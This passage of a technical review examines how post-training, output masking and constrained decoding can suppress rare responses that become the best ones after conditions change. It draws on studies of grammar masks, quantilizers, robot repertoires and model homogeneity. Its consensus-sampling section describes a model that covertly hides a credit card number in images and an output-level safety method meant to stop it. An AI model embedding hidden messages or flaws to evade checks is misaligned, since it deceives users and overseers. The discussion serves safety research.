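A softmax gives every text some nonzero probability, so it is true but almost uninformative that the base model gave the proof a tiny one. If a proof takes 100 independent steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it produces the whole proof about once in 5 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. Training that only makes each step more reliable can therefore turn a proof that was practically impossible to sample into one that appears after a few tries. The experiments by Yue and colleagues, on models with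 at most 32 billion parameters, do not rule this out, and they are weak evidence for a general limit on what RLVR can achieve.

The manuscripts list only one model's successes, so they can't be used to tell what the same training removed. Finding the losses would require giving the same 4,000 problems to the model from before reinforcement learning, sampling it many times, and looking for problems that only the earlier version solves. The model made no reported progress on roughly 3,600 of the problems. Most were probably too hard for any version, but the published results don't rule out that an earlier version would have solved a few. ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175, and a list of only the 48 would not have shown the losses.

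The results also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of a larger base model, better training data or more computation per problem. They also come from a field where conditions do not change in the way that matters for Stillman's claim, since a proof that was correct during training is still correct afterwards. In tax advice, by contrast, a verifier built on last year's law would mark this year's correct answer as wrong when the law had changed, and training would have made that answer less likely in almost every group where it appeared.

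## Hard rules on what a system may output

Post-training can make an output extremely rare but not impossible. A bank whose software reads a model's answers as payment instructions needs every answer to be in the right format, and a developer may want some outputs never to appear. Hard rules guarantee both by setting the probability of forbidden outputs to exactly zero, whatever the prompt.

### Masking one token at a time

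A formal grammar defines exactly which texts are valid, for example in a programming language or in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. In grammar-constrained decoding, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text before each token is drawn. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. Unlike top-p and top-k, which remove only unlikely tokens, this method can remove the most likely one.

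The finished text is always valid, but it may not be one the model would normally have written. Suppose the model starts an answer with opening A 90% of the time and with opening B 10% of the time. Without a mask, it would reach a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Valid answers starting with A would then make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of all draws, and those starting with B would make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so about 91% of valid answers would start with B. The mask allows both openings because both can lead to a valid ending, so the system still picks A 90% of the time. It then forces the model towards an ending it would otherwise have reached only 1% of the time.

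The exact correction, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives, is to give each next token the probability

p(token) × h(text with the token) / h(text so far),

where h is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to finish validly. For opening B, this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099, or 91%. The difficulty is computing h, which means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a small example in which the sum is easy. A model writes five random binary digits, and the rule accepts 00000 and anything that starts with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

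This distortion never makes a valid output less likely than it was before the rule, because the mask divides the probability of each allowed token by the total for all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. In the example, valid answers that start with B rise from 9% of draws to 10%, but strained answers that start with A make up the other 90%.

Banning a word can do more damage. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) discusses a ban on the word "malaria". A model that took the ban into account from the start would avoid sentences that lead up to the word. A masked model may still write "a growing number of mosquitoes raises the risk of" and then have to finish with something else. If it names another disease, the ban has made a correct warning false.

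### Keeping the guarantee without the distortion

Kim and colleagues define the ideal as the model's own distribution with the invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any that obeys the rule. They prove that, in general, no practical model that writes one token at a time can match it exactly, regardless of training.

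In the proof, a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts the text only if the solution is correct. The ideal distribution then contains only solvable puzzles, so a model that matched it would have to avoid unsolvable ones before writing any solution. Anyone could then use such a model to test quickly whether a puzzle was solvable, by checking whether the model gave it any probability. The theorem assumes that P is not equal to NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. This assumption implies that no fast test works for every such puzzle. A model can match the ideal distribution exactly under some much easier rules, such as one that only fixes how the text begins.

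Rejection sampling avoids the problem by applying the rule only to complete outputs. The system draws from the original model until an output passes, which produces exactly the ideal distribution. This takes about ten attempts per valid answer with openings A and B, but far more when valid outputs are rare. Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from a small model and required them to contain the word "amazing". Only 0.23% did, so each valid text took about 435 attempts.

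The proposed remedy, GUARD, first trains a second model to approximate the ideal distribution and then applies rejection sampling to that model's outputs. This raised the acceptance rate almost 180-fold, to about 40%, and the accepted texts stayed close to the ideal distribution. Simply asking the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts more alike, with an average similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for both GUARD and the ideal distribution. The word also tended to appear near the beginning of the texts.

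Özgü and colleagues offer a correction that needs less computation because it estimates h from information the grammar software already keeps. On average, its KL divergence from the ideal was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on, so that it can learn which openings lead to good completions.

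Models that produce images or scientific data have a similar problem when a rule requires some of their numbers to add up to a fixed total, such as zero for the charges in a neutral molecule. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Deep Generative Models under Hard Linear Equality Constraints* that changing a finished sample as little as possible to fit the rule tends to give an improbable result. Restricting the distribution before sampling from it worked better on every benchmark they tried.

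### When the rule itself is wrong

All these corrections assume that the rule accepts every good output. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that rejects some good outputs. The rule is a checker for the programming language TypeScript, and it blocks any token that it classifies as unable to lead to a correct program. The checker doesn't support some legitimate features, including calls to functions that the program defines further down. A small model running without the checker wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them (23%).

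In one case, the model was about to call a function named isPalindrome, which it would normally have defined a few lines later. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. With the checker on, the best model's success rate on one set of problems fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

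Biagiola and colleagues then tested a much simpler language, TOML, for which they could build a rule that accepted every valid file. That rule improved results by 2.5% to 54%, depending on the model. When they removed features from the rule, success fell by as much as 97% compared with the complete version. The damage therefore comes mainly from the rule excluding good outputs.

A complete rule can become incomplete when conditions change, even if nobody edits it. For example, a hospital form whose list of diagnoses dates from 2019 has no entry for COVID-19. A model that can only choose from the list has to pick another disease, however clearly the doctor's notes describe COVID-19. Stillman describes this situation, which a better prompt can't fix.

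Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to write programs that the TypeScript checker would accept. On one set of problems, the share of unmasked programs that passed the checker rose from 72% to 92%. The training narrowed the gap between masked and unmasked results, partly because the smaller model became less accurate without the mask. A model that has learned to avoid a feature may also keep avoiding it after someone corrects the checker that rejected it.

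### Format rules and reasoning

A rule about format may allow the right answer but leave the model no room to work it out. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, including JSON and XML. For six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4-nano, which lost under 3 points in mathematics when asked for XML, lost 59 when a mask enforced it.

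*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports much larger losses for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems in ordinary prose and 52.5% in JSON, whereas Lee and colleagues had found that the same model scored about a point higher in mathematics with JSON. The tests differ enough to explain the disagreement. Fan used only the hardest problems and a long template with many fields, and Haiku lost points largely because it reached the length limit before finishing. Letting it reason in prose and then convert the result to JSON recovered about 80% of the loss.

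In Fan's most extreme test, GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answer through a function call, which in practice left no room for visible reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model could still submit any number, but it rarely found the correct one without the intermediate steps. Unusual situations probably require more reasoning than familiar ones, so this loss could be worst after a sudden change. Separating the reasoning from the formatting is an easy way to avoid most of it.

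### Consensus sampling

Grammar rules require someone to define which outputs are acceptable, and for some dangers nobody can. A model might hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that inspecting the output alone cannot reliably reveal some of these. Their method compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output. The user chooses how many models, s, to assume are safe, without having to know which ones, and a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works like this:

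1. The system picks one of the models at random and draws an output from it.
2. It looks up the probability that every model gives to that output.
3. It averages the s lowest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all of them. This ratio is the chance that it returns the output.
4. If it doesn't return the output, it starts another round. After R rounds without a result, it abstains.

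With R rounds, the probability of a harmful output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however one defines harm. Suppose two of three models each produce a harmful output once in a million answers. With s = 2 and four rounds, the risk is at most 4 in a million, even if an attacker controls the third model.

Consensus sampling rarely returns a good answer that only one model is likely to give. Suppose a tax law changes and only one of three models reflects the change. That model gives the new, correct answer a probability of 90% and the old one 5%, while the other two give the new answer 0.1% and the old one 90%. Using the answer of a randomly chosen model would be correct 30% of the time. With s set to 2, consensus sampling returns the correct answer in 0.1% of rounds and the old one in 47.5%. Kalai and colleagues accept this kind of loss because a lone "genius"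 model could also be the malicious one.

Abstaining has some value after a change, because it can alert people that the models no longer agree. It gives no warning if most of the models are out of date in the same way, as in the tax example.

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. The system never returned one of those pictures, and with four rounds it never abstained. The test was small, and the source that hid the number was easy to detect because it gave every picture without the number a probability of zero. Long texts are harder because even safe models often give very different probabilities to the same exact wording, so the system would abstain most of the time. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

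### Staying close to the data

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions and their results to train a program to choose actions. It is useful where experiments would be dangerous, as in medicine. But when a program compares many actions, the one with the highest estimated value is often one that rarely appears in the record and did well by luck. Some methods therefore forbid actions that rarely or never appear in the record, and others lower an action's estimated value when there is little evidence for it.

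For a single choice with results between 0 and 1, a standard version subtracts a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

from each action's average result, where n is the number of times the action appears and δ is the accepted chance that the true average lies further away than the margin. The program picks the action with the highest remaining score. If all the margins hold, its choice is worse than any given alternative by at most twice that alternative's margin. A well-documented action therefore can't be much better than the chosen one, but a rarely tried action could be.

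Suppose a hospital's records show that one treatment worked in 70% of 10,000 cases and another worked in all 4 cases where doctors tried it. With δ at 5%, the margins are 0.014 and 0.68, and subtracting them from the success rates gives scores of 0.69 and 0.32. The program picks the common treatment, and would keep picking it until the other treatment had worked in 19 cases out of 19. It would never pick a treatment that doctors had not tried.

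This caution is reasonable while the records describe the patients arriving now. If a new strain of a disease makes the common treatment useless, the treatment's margin is still 0.014, because the formula measures the amount of data, not whether it still applies. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the restriction keeps the program away from the alternatives.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from a 2016 paper, is designed for cases where the score a system tries to raise leaves out something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action may find a plan that makes money by causing one.

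A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as how often human traders would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best ones until they account for a chosen share q of the probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, provided hidden costs are never negative. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. Preference training with a KL penalty sets no such fixed limit.

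If traders would choose the market-crashing plan once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q at 10% chooses it at most once in 1,000. The same limit applies to a very good plan. Suppose the base distribution comes from policy advisers in 2018, who would have recommended a national lockdown once in a million cases. Even if the score correctly ranks a lockdown first during a pandemic, the quantilizer recommends it at most once in 100,000 cases. If the score is also out of date, a lockdown may fall outside the top 10%, in which case the quantilizer never recommends it. Whatever the score, the quantilizer cannot recommend an action that the advisers would never have recommended.

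The guarantee also weakens when a system makes several decisions in a row. Over ten decisions, each with q at 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

The online essay *when to use quantilization* shows that the best way to choose an action depends on what the score might miss. If the score could miss unlimited losses but no gains, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it could miss unlimited gains but only limited losses, copying the base distribution or picking the top-scoring action can do better. If it could miss unlimited gains and unlimited losses, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. According to the essay, this last case is the most realistic for fully general, autonomous tasks. It would justify a stricter limit than a quantilizer's, which would make an unprecedented response even harder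 to reach.

### When exclusion is the right choice

It can be right to exclude a good output if nobody can tell it apart from a disastrous one in time. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 99% of a system's unusual proposals gain 50 points each and 1% lose 10,000 each. The average proposal then loses about 50 points, so a rule that blocks them all does better than one that allows them all, even though nearly every blocked proposal is good.

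A verifier that passes 80% of the good proposals and only 5% of the disastrous ones turns the average loss into a gain of about 35 points per proposal. A verifier that passes half of each kind only halves the loss. The case for a hard rule therefore depends on how well someone can check individual outputs, and on how much harm a disastrous one would do if it got through.

By this standard, the strict TypeScript checker is hard to defend in ordinary programming. A compiler can check a finished program in seconds and a failure does little harm, so the checker doesn't need to block nearly a quarter of the valid programs. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are different because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request, and the attacker can easily invent an emergency to justify it. Any harm would become visible only after the system had answered. A ban that also blocks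 the researcher may well be justified, although the researcher's need could be greatest during a real outbreak.

A change in conditions can also make the verifier worse. In the example, the verifier has to catch at least 60% of the disastrous proposals for the system to gain on average. If it caught 95% in tests but only half in the new situation, the system would lose an average of about 10 points per proposal, and blocking them all would again be the better choice.

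## What happens when conditions change

Lost outputs support Stillman's claim only if some of them would have been the best responses after conditions changed. An objection raised at the start is that a prompt describing the new situation may make a formerly rare response likely.

### How a description changes the odds

Suppose 1 in 10,000 texts about public health recommends a national lockdown. Half of the texts that recommend one first describe a deadly, fast-spreading virus, and so does 1 in 20,000 of the texts that don't. So about half of the texts with such a description go on to recommend a lockdown. A base model that predicts these texts well would give the recommendation a probability of 1 in 10,000 when given only the topic, and about 1 in 2 when also given the description.

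Temperature and truncation would then do little harm. If the two answers differ by one word and are equally likely, a temperature of 0.5 leaves them equally likely and top-p at 0.9 keeps both.

Preference training can make a response less likely whatever the prompt contains. Suppose the reward model always scores lockdown advice 0.5 points below milder advice. Perfect training with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 divides the odds of lockdown advice by about 148. The description in the prompt still raises those odds about 10,000-fold, but the trained model recommends a lockdown in only 0.7% of its answers, compared with 50% for the base model.

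If the reward model instead scored lockdown advice highly whenever the prompt described a deadly outbreak, training would not suppress that advice for those prompts. The objection therefore depends on whether the training signal changes with context, even in situations that raters have never judged.

### Changes the model cannot see

A description of the conditions helps only if the model receives it. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) lists several ways in which the conditions a system faces can differ from its historical data. The system can observe some changes, such as those in the weather or incoming orders, and adjust its decisions. It can detect others only through noisy measurements of something hidden. A move to a new market or season may require correcting the old data.

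Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard question about ordering stock. If each unsold item costs h and each missed sale costs b, the best order is large enough to cover demand in a share b/(b + h) of cases. For example, if an unsold mask costs a pharmacy 1 and a missed sale costs it 9, the pharmacy should order enough to cover demand 90% of the time. If daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 90. If an outbreak then shifts that range to between 100 and 200, the best order becomes 190, which costs an average of 45 a day, while the old order of 90 costs 540.

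A chatbot whose training ended before the outbreak would probably suggest about 90 masks if the pharmacist didn't mention the outbreak. If its answers were more varied, it might occasionally suggest 190, but a verifier using the old sales figures would reject that number.

### Changes the model misreads

A system can also receive evidence of a change and fail to use it. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents, language models that carry out tasks by acting in an environment such as a command line. Its software, AGNI, starts from a successful attempt at a task and identifies an assumption behind it, such as where a tool is or how it behaves. It then changes the environment so that the assumption is false, keeping the goal the same and checking that the task is still solvable. Across three sets of tasks, the agents did substantially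 worse after such changes. They often came across evidence of the change but did not identify its cause or revise their strategy.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar games, gives some reason to suspect that agents' strategies lack variety. Human players varied their strategies more between attempts, while agents more often reused strategies that had already worked. Agents could also learn more slowly when only the layout or characters changed and the rules stayed the same. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) uses hidden rules that drift over time, so an agent has to decide when to look for new evidence and when to abandon its old hypothesis. Current agents are weak at both.

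These results show that an agent may respond unsuitably even when it can see that conditions have changed, but they don't show that post-training is the cause. Testing that would require comparing each agent with the same model before its outputs were narrowed. An agent might also reuse an old strategy because the prompt contains a record of its past successes, even though this context is supposed to help it respond to the change.

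### Whether instructions still work after post-training

Agents in these tests have to discover the change for themselves. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied an easier case, in which the prompt states what perspective the answer should take. The paper calls a model's ability to follow such an instruction its steerability, and calls how the model answers without the instruction its default.

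The 2,953 questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of 12 runs. They used 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. More than half of the test questions were about work or family, two topics absent from the training questions.

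The researchers asked each test question first without guidance, then with an instruction to follow one side's principle or the other's. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested answer under both instructions. They also asked the model which answer matched a given principle, to test whether it could recognise what the instruction called for. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 before training, after supervised fine-tuning towards one side, and after further training on recognition questions alone.

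| Measure | Before | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions towards both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the matching answer for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided fine-tuning left the model almost unable to adopt a perspective named in the prompt, including on questions about work and family. It gave its default answer instead. This would defeat the objection that adding context to the prompt is enough to get the appropriate response.

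The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. An AI judge rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 means full agreement with the instruction and 4 means neutral. When the instruction went against the training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue for a view it almost never picked from a list. Much of the collapse was therefore specific to the multiple-choice format of the training.

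The recovery also suggests that fine-tuning left much of the model's ability to follow instructions intact. After recognition training, the model followed instructions again while mostly keeping its trained default, so a narrow default does not have to make a model hard to steer. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may explain part of the improvement. Recognition also does not fully explain steerability, since before training the model followed instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. On a separate set of political survey questions, fine-tuning raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

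When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the strength of the KL penalty greatly affected its steerability. Steerability stayed above 80% with a penalty weight β of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical. The pattern was less clear for Llama-3.1 with RLHF. Its ability to follow instructions in free text declined at every penalty weight, and some of the largest declines came with stronger penalties.

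Dierking and colleagues designed their training to isolate one cause, and it was far more one-sided than a commercial assistant's. Every training question on a dimension favoured the same side, and nothing rewarded the model for following an instruction to take the other. Developers of commercial assistants do reward following instructions, so their models probably lose much less steerability. But they may still lose some, since Sorensen and colleagues, whom Dierking and colleagues cite, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

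Following a request to take a stated side is also easier for a model than working out from a description of new facts that its usual answer is wrong. Goyal and colleagues studied something closer to the second task when they examined how far models rely on information in the prompt that contradicts facts they have memorised. This reliance first rose and then fell during instruction fine-tuning. A tax assistant that reads this year's rate in its prompt and still answers with last year's would be failing in this way.

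### What robots gain from keeping alternatives

The clearest evidence that variety helps after a change comes from robots, most of them simulated. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward, and often settles on a single way of doing a task. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus proportional to the policy's entropy, so the policy keeps using several methods if they earn nearly as much reward as the best one. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this approach protects against some changes in the rewards and in how the environment responds to actions.

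A single decision with α = 1 shows why it works for rewards. Suppose an opponent can lower the reward r(a) of each action a by an amount δ(a), which may be negative, as long as ln Σ e^δ(a) is at most ε. If the policy picks action a with probability π(a), the opponent does the most damage with δ(a) = ε + ln π(a), which takes the most from the actions that the policy uses most. The expected reward is then

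Σ π(a) r(a) + H − ε,

where H is the policy's entropy. Since ε is fixed, the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy has the best worst case. If two actions earn 2 and 1, that policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Compared with always picking the better one, it earns 0.27 points less when nothing changes and 0.31 points more in the worst case.

This protection is small. With two actions, the entropy term adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69 points, compared with the 110 points lost when conditions change in the invented example at the start of the report. The guarantee for changes in the environment also requires training on a more pessimistic version of the reward. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only when the weight on entropy is fairly large.

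In two simulations, a maximum-entropy policy handled changed conditions better than an ordinary one. In the first, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got round it. In the second, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded when it moved 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and neither did when it moved further.

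In a navigation task, random noise was a poor substitute for learned variety. Adding noise to the ordinary policy's actions could get the agent past a new obstacle, but it also sent the agent into heavily penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy varied its path less near those areas and more where there was room. Raising a language model's temperature has a similar drawback to adding noise.

In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained five policies for the same task. Each policy earned a bonus for behaving in a recognisably different way from the others, but only while its reward stayed close to the best achievable. After conditions changed, the system tried each policy once and kept the one that earned the most. The table gives the five policies' scores on a task in which a simulated running robot must reach a target despite a brief force on one of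 its joints. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 100 | −89 | −93 | −88 | −108 | −84 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 700 | −1,047 | −952 | −770 | −1,759 | −914 |

Policy 5 was the best under training conditions and policy 3 was the worst, but at a force of 500, policy 3 was the best by a wide margin. A developer who had kept only the top policy from training would have discarded the one that later worked best, which is the pattern Stillman describes. The scores vary widely, so the exact ranking may be partly luck, but across most of the tests the system with five distinct policies was at least as robust as ordinary maximum-entropy training. Policies that learned only to differ from one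 another, with no reward for the task, seldom completed it.

The theory behind this method covers only cases where the best policy after a change was already nearly the best before it. A national lockdown would have been terrible advice in an ordinary year, so a developer who kept only near-optimal advice would have excluded it.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a repertoire for a six-legged robot that kept gaits whether or not they were near-optimal. Before using the robot, they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each pattern of leg use, including patterns that barely used one leg. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. When the robot's performance dropped, it tried a promising gait, measured its speed and updated the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until it found a gait that reached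 at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait on the map.

With one leg missing, a standard hand-designed gait moved the robot at 0.04 metres per second, while the gaits found by this method reached a median of 0.21. With two legs missing, the speeds were 0.05 and 0.17. Across four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute to recover, without being told what was broken. A standard search that started without the map found no working gait, so the repertoire made the recovery possible even though the robot could not sense the damage directly.

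The robot's task was much easier than giving advice in a crisis because walking speed was still the right measure of success after the damage, the robot could measure it within seconds, and a bad gait did little harm. A government can't try eight lockdown policies in a minute and keep the best. A language model that writes software is closer to the robot's situation, since it can often test several programs safely.

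### Less variety and better results on new inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between variety and robustness. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, using models with 7 billion parameters. They trained some models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on summarising news articles. They trained others to follow instructions and tested them on requests from other datasets and on requests with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

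Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new inputs, although its summaries were much less varied on two of three measures. Part of its advantage on new inputs came from already doing better on familiar ones. Its performance dropped less than supervised fine-tuning's on requests with several steps, but about the same amount or slightly more on easier new inputs. The requests with several steps were the hardest new inputs in the instruction tests, so a harmful loss of variety should have been most visible there.

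For summaries, Best-of-N, in which the reward model selects one of 16 answers from the fine-tuned model, did better than both RLHF and the fine-tuned model alone. It preserved the fine-tuned model's variety, and it worked on news articles because the reward model could still identify good summaries there, predicting people's choices with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts. On the instruction tasks, however, RLHF did better than Best-of-N.

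Kirk and colleagues changed the inputs but not the standard for judging the outputs, since a good summary of a news article has much the same qualities as a good summary of a Reddit post. Their results show that a narrower model can perform well on unfamiliar material, but not what happens when an answer that raters used to dislike becomes the best one.

Few studies restrict a model's outputs, change which response is best, and then measure how much performance drops. The robot experiments come close to this design for movement. Among the language-model studies, the work by Dierking and colleagues is the closest, but its prompt specifies which answer the model should prefer.

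A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training on pairs of prompts that are identical except that one describes a change that reverses the best answer. One prompt might ask a tax question under the old law, and the other might add the text of a new law. If post-training makes the new answer rarer only when the prompt omits the new law, it has changed the default without doing harm. If the answer is also rarer when the prompt includes the new law, post-training has made a needed response harder to get. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so a lightly fine-tuned version might be the fairest starting point. The test would also need thousands of samples per prompt to detect rare answers, far more than the 16 that Kirk and colleagues drew.

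### Two rare moves in AlphaGo's 2016 match

A system can find one rare possibility and mishandle another, as the program AlphaGo did in its Go match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaGo*, gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for two moves in the match. AlphaGo played one of them, move 37 of the second game, and Lee played the other, move 78 of the fourth.

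AlphaGo combined a look-ahead search with a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained it on thousands of games between experts and then had it play against versions of itself. The two probabilities almost certainly come from a policy network, since a value network does not estimate how likely a move is.

If AlphaGo had drawn its moves at random from those probabilities, it would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 tries. Instead, it searched the positions that the move led to, rated them as good, and chose the move. The move surprised Go players and helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo could find such an unlikely move because it did more than sample and could evaluate positions well. The rules of Go also stayed the same, so what the value network had learned in training still applied.

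Lee's move 78 was a rare event, but AlphaGo only had to respond to the move, not generate it. The program received the move as input as soon as Lee played it. Demis Hassabis, who led the team, said AlphaGo made its mistake in its reply, at move 79, when the value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% (NPR, 2016). The estimate did not collapse until move 87, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

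Go players debated the cause in a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. One recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that the probability of move 78 was less than 1 in 10,000, and guessed that the search had therefore looked at few continuations before Lee played it. Another said that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on its reply, move 79, and that thinking longer probably would not have helped, because its estimate of its chances stayed high until move 87. Both explanations could be partly right, but the late drop in the estimate suggests that the program misjudged the position as well as searching too little. One player argued that a stronger reply to move 78, next to the one AlphaGo chose, would have left Lee in a worse position.

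## When many systems share the same limits

The experiments described so far test one system at a time, but Stillman's larger worry is that many similarly restricted systems will together make a crash worse. That can happen only if developers train their models on similar data by similar methods, the models give similar answers to the same question, and people or programs act on those answers at about the same time, in a setting where simultaneous action does harm.

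A shared answer is often harmless. If every chatbot tells its users to boil their water after a flood, the advice works as well for a million households as for one. Buying a stock is different because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Suppose a stock trades at 100, is worth 105 to funds that want safety in a crash, and rises by 0.05 each time a fund buys a share. If 1,000 funds buy one share each, the price climbs to 150, and the average fund loses about 20 by paying about 125 for a share worth 105. If the funds spread their purchases evenly over 20 equally good stocks, the average price is about 101 and the average fund gains nearly 4.

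The funds could achieve that spread with a single model if it chose among the 20 stocks at random. Preference training reduces this randomness. In the geometry example from Slocum and colleagues, an answer preferred by 60% of raters would make up about 98% of the trained model's answers. If raters were divided in the same way over two equally safe stocks, a thousand funds choosing in proportion to the raters' preferences would split 600 to 400, but a thousand following the trained model would split about 983 to 17. The result would be the same if every fund's model came from a different developer, provided the raters had similar preferences. This supports Stillman's view that similar constraints can make different models act alike, but it is a calculation that assumes perfect training and not an observation of a market.

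### How similar the answers of different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each. They used the same kind of program as Karouzos and colleagues to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for a phone case shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

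Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, though all 50 could have come from one if every model had answered in its own distinct way.

A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that two answers share the same ideas. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which raises their score even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between two models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above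 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't fully explain their similarity. Without a comparable set of human answers, nobody can tell whether models are more alike than people are.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 other models and found one dominant comparison, the river, and many rare ones. Of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river.

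Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the rare answers are still available and that changing the prompt can bring out more variety, which helps someone looking for an unusual idea. But if 85% of systems recommended the same stock, the rare recommendations of the rest would do little to prevent crowding. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, so agreement is probably below 85% for most requests.

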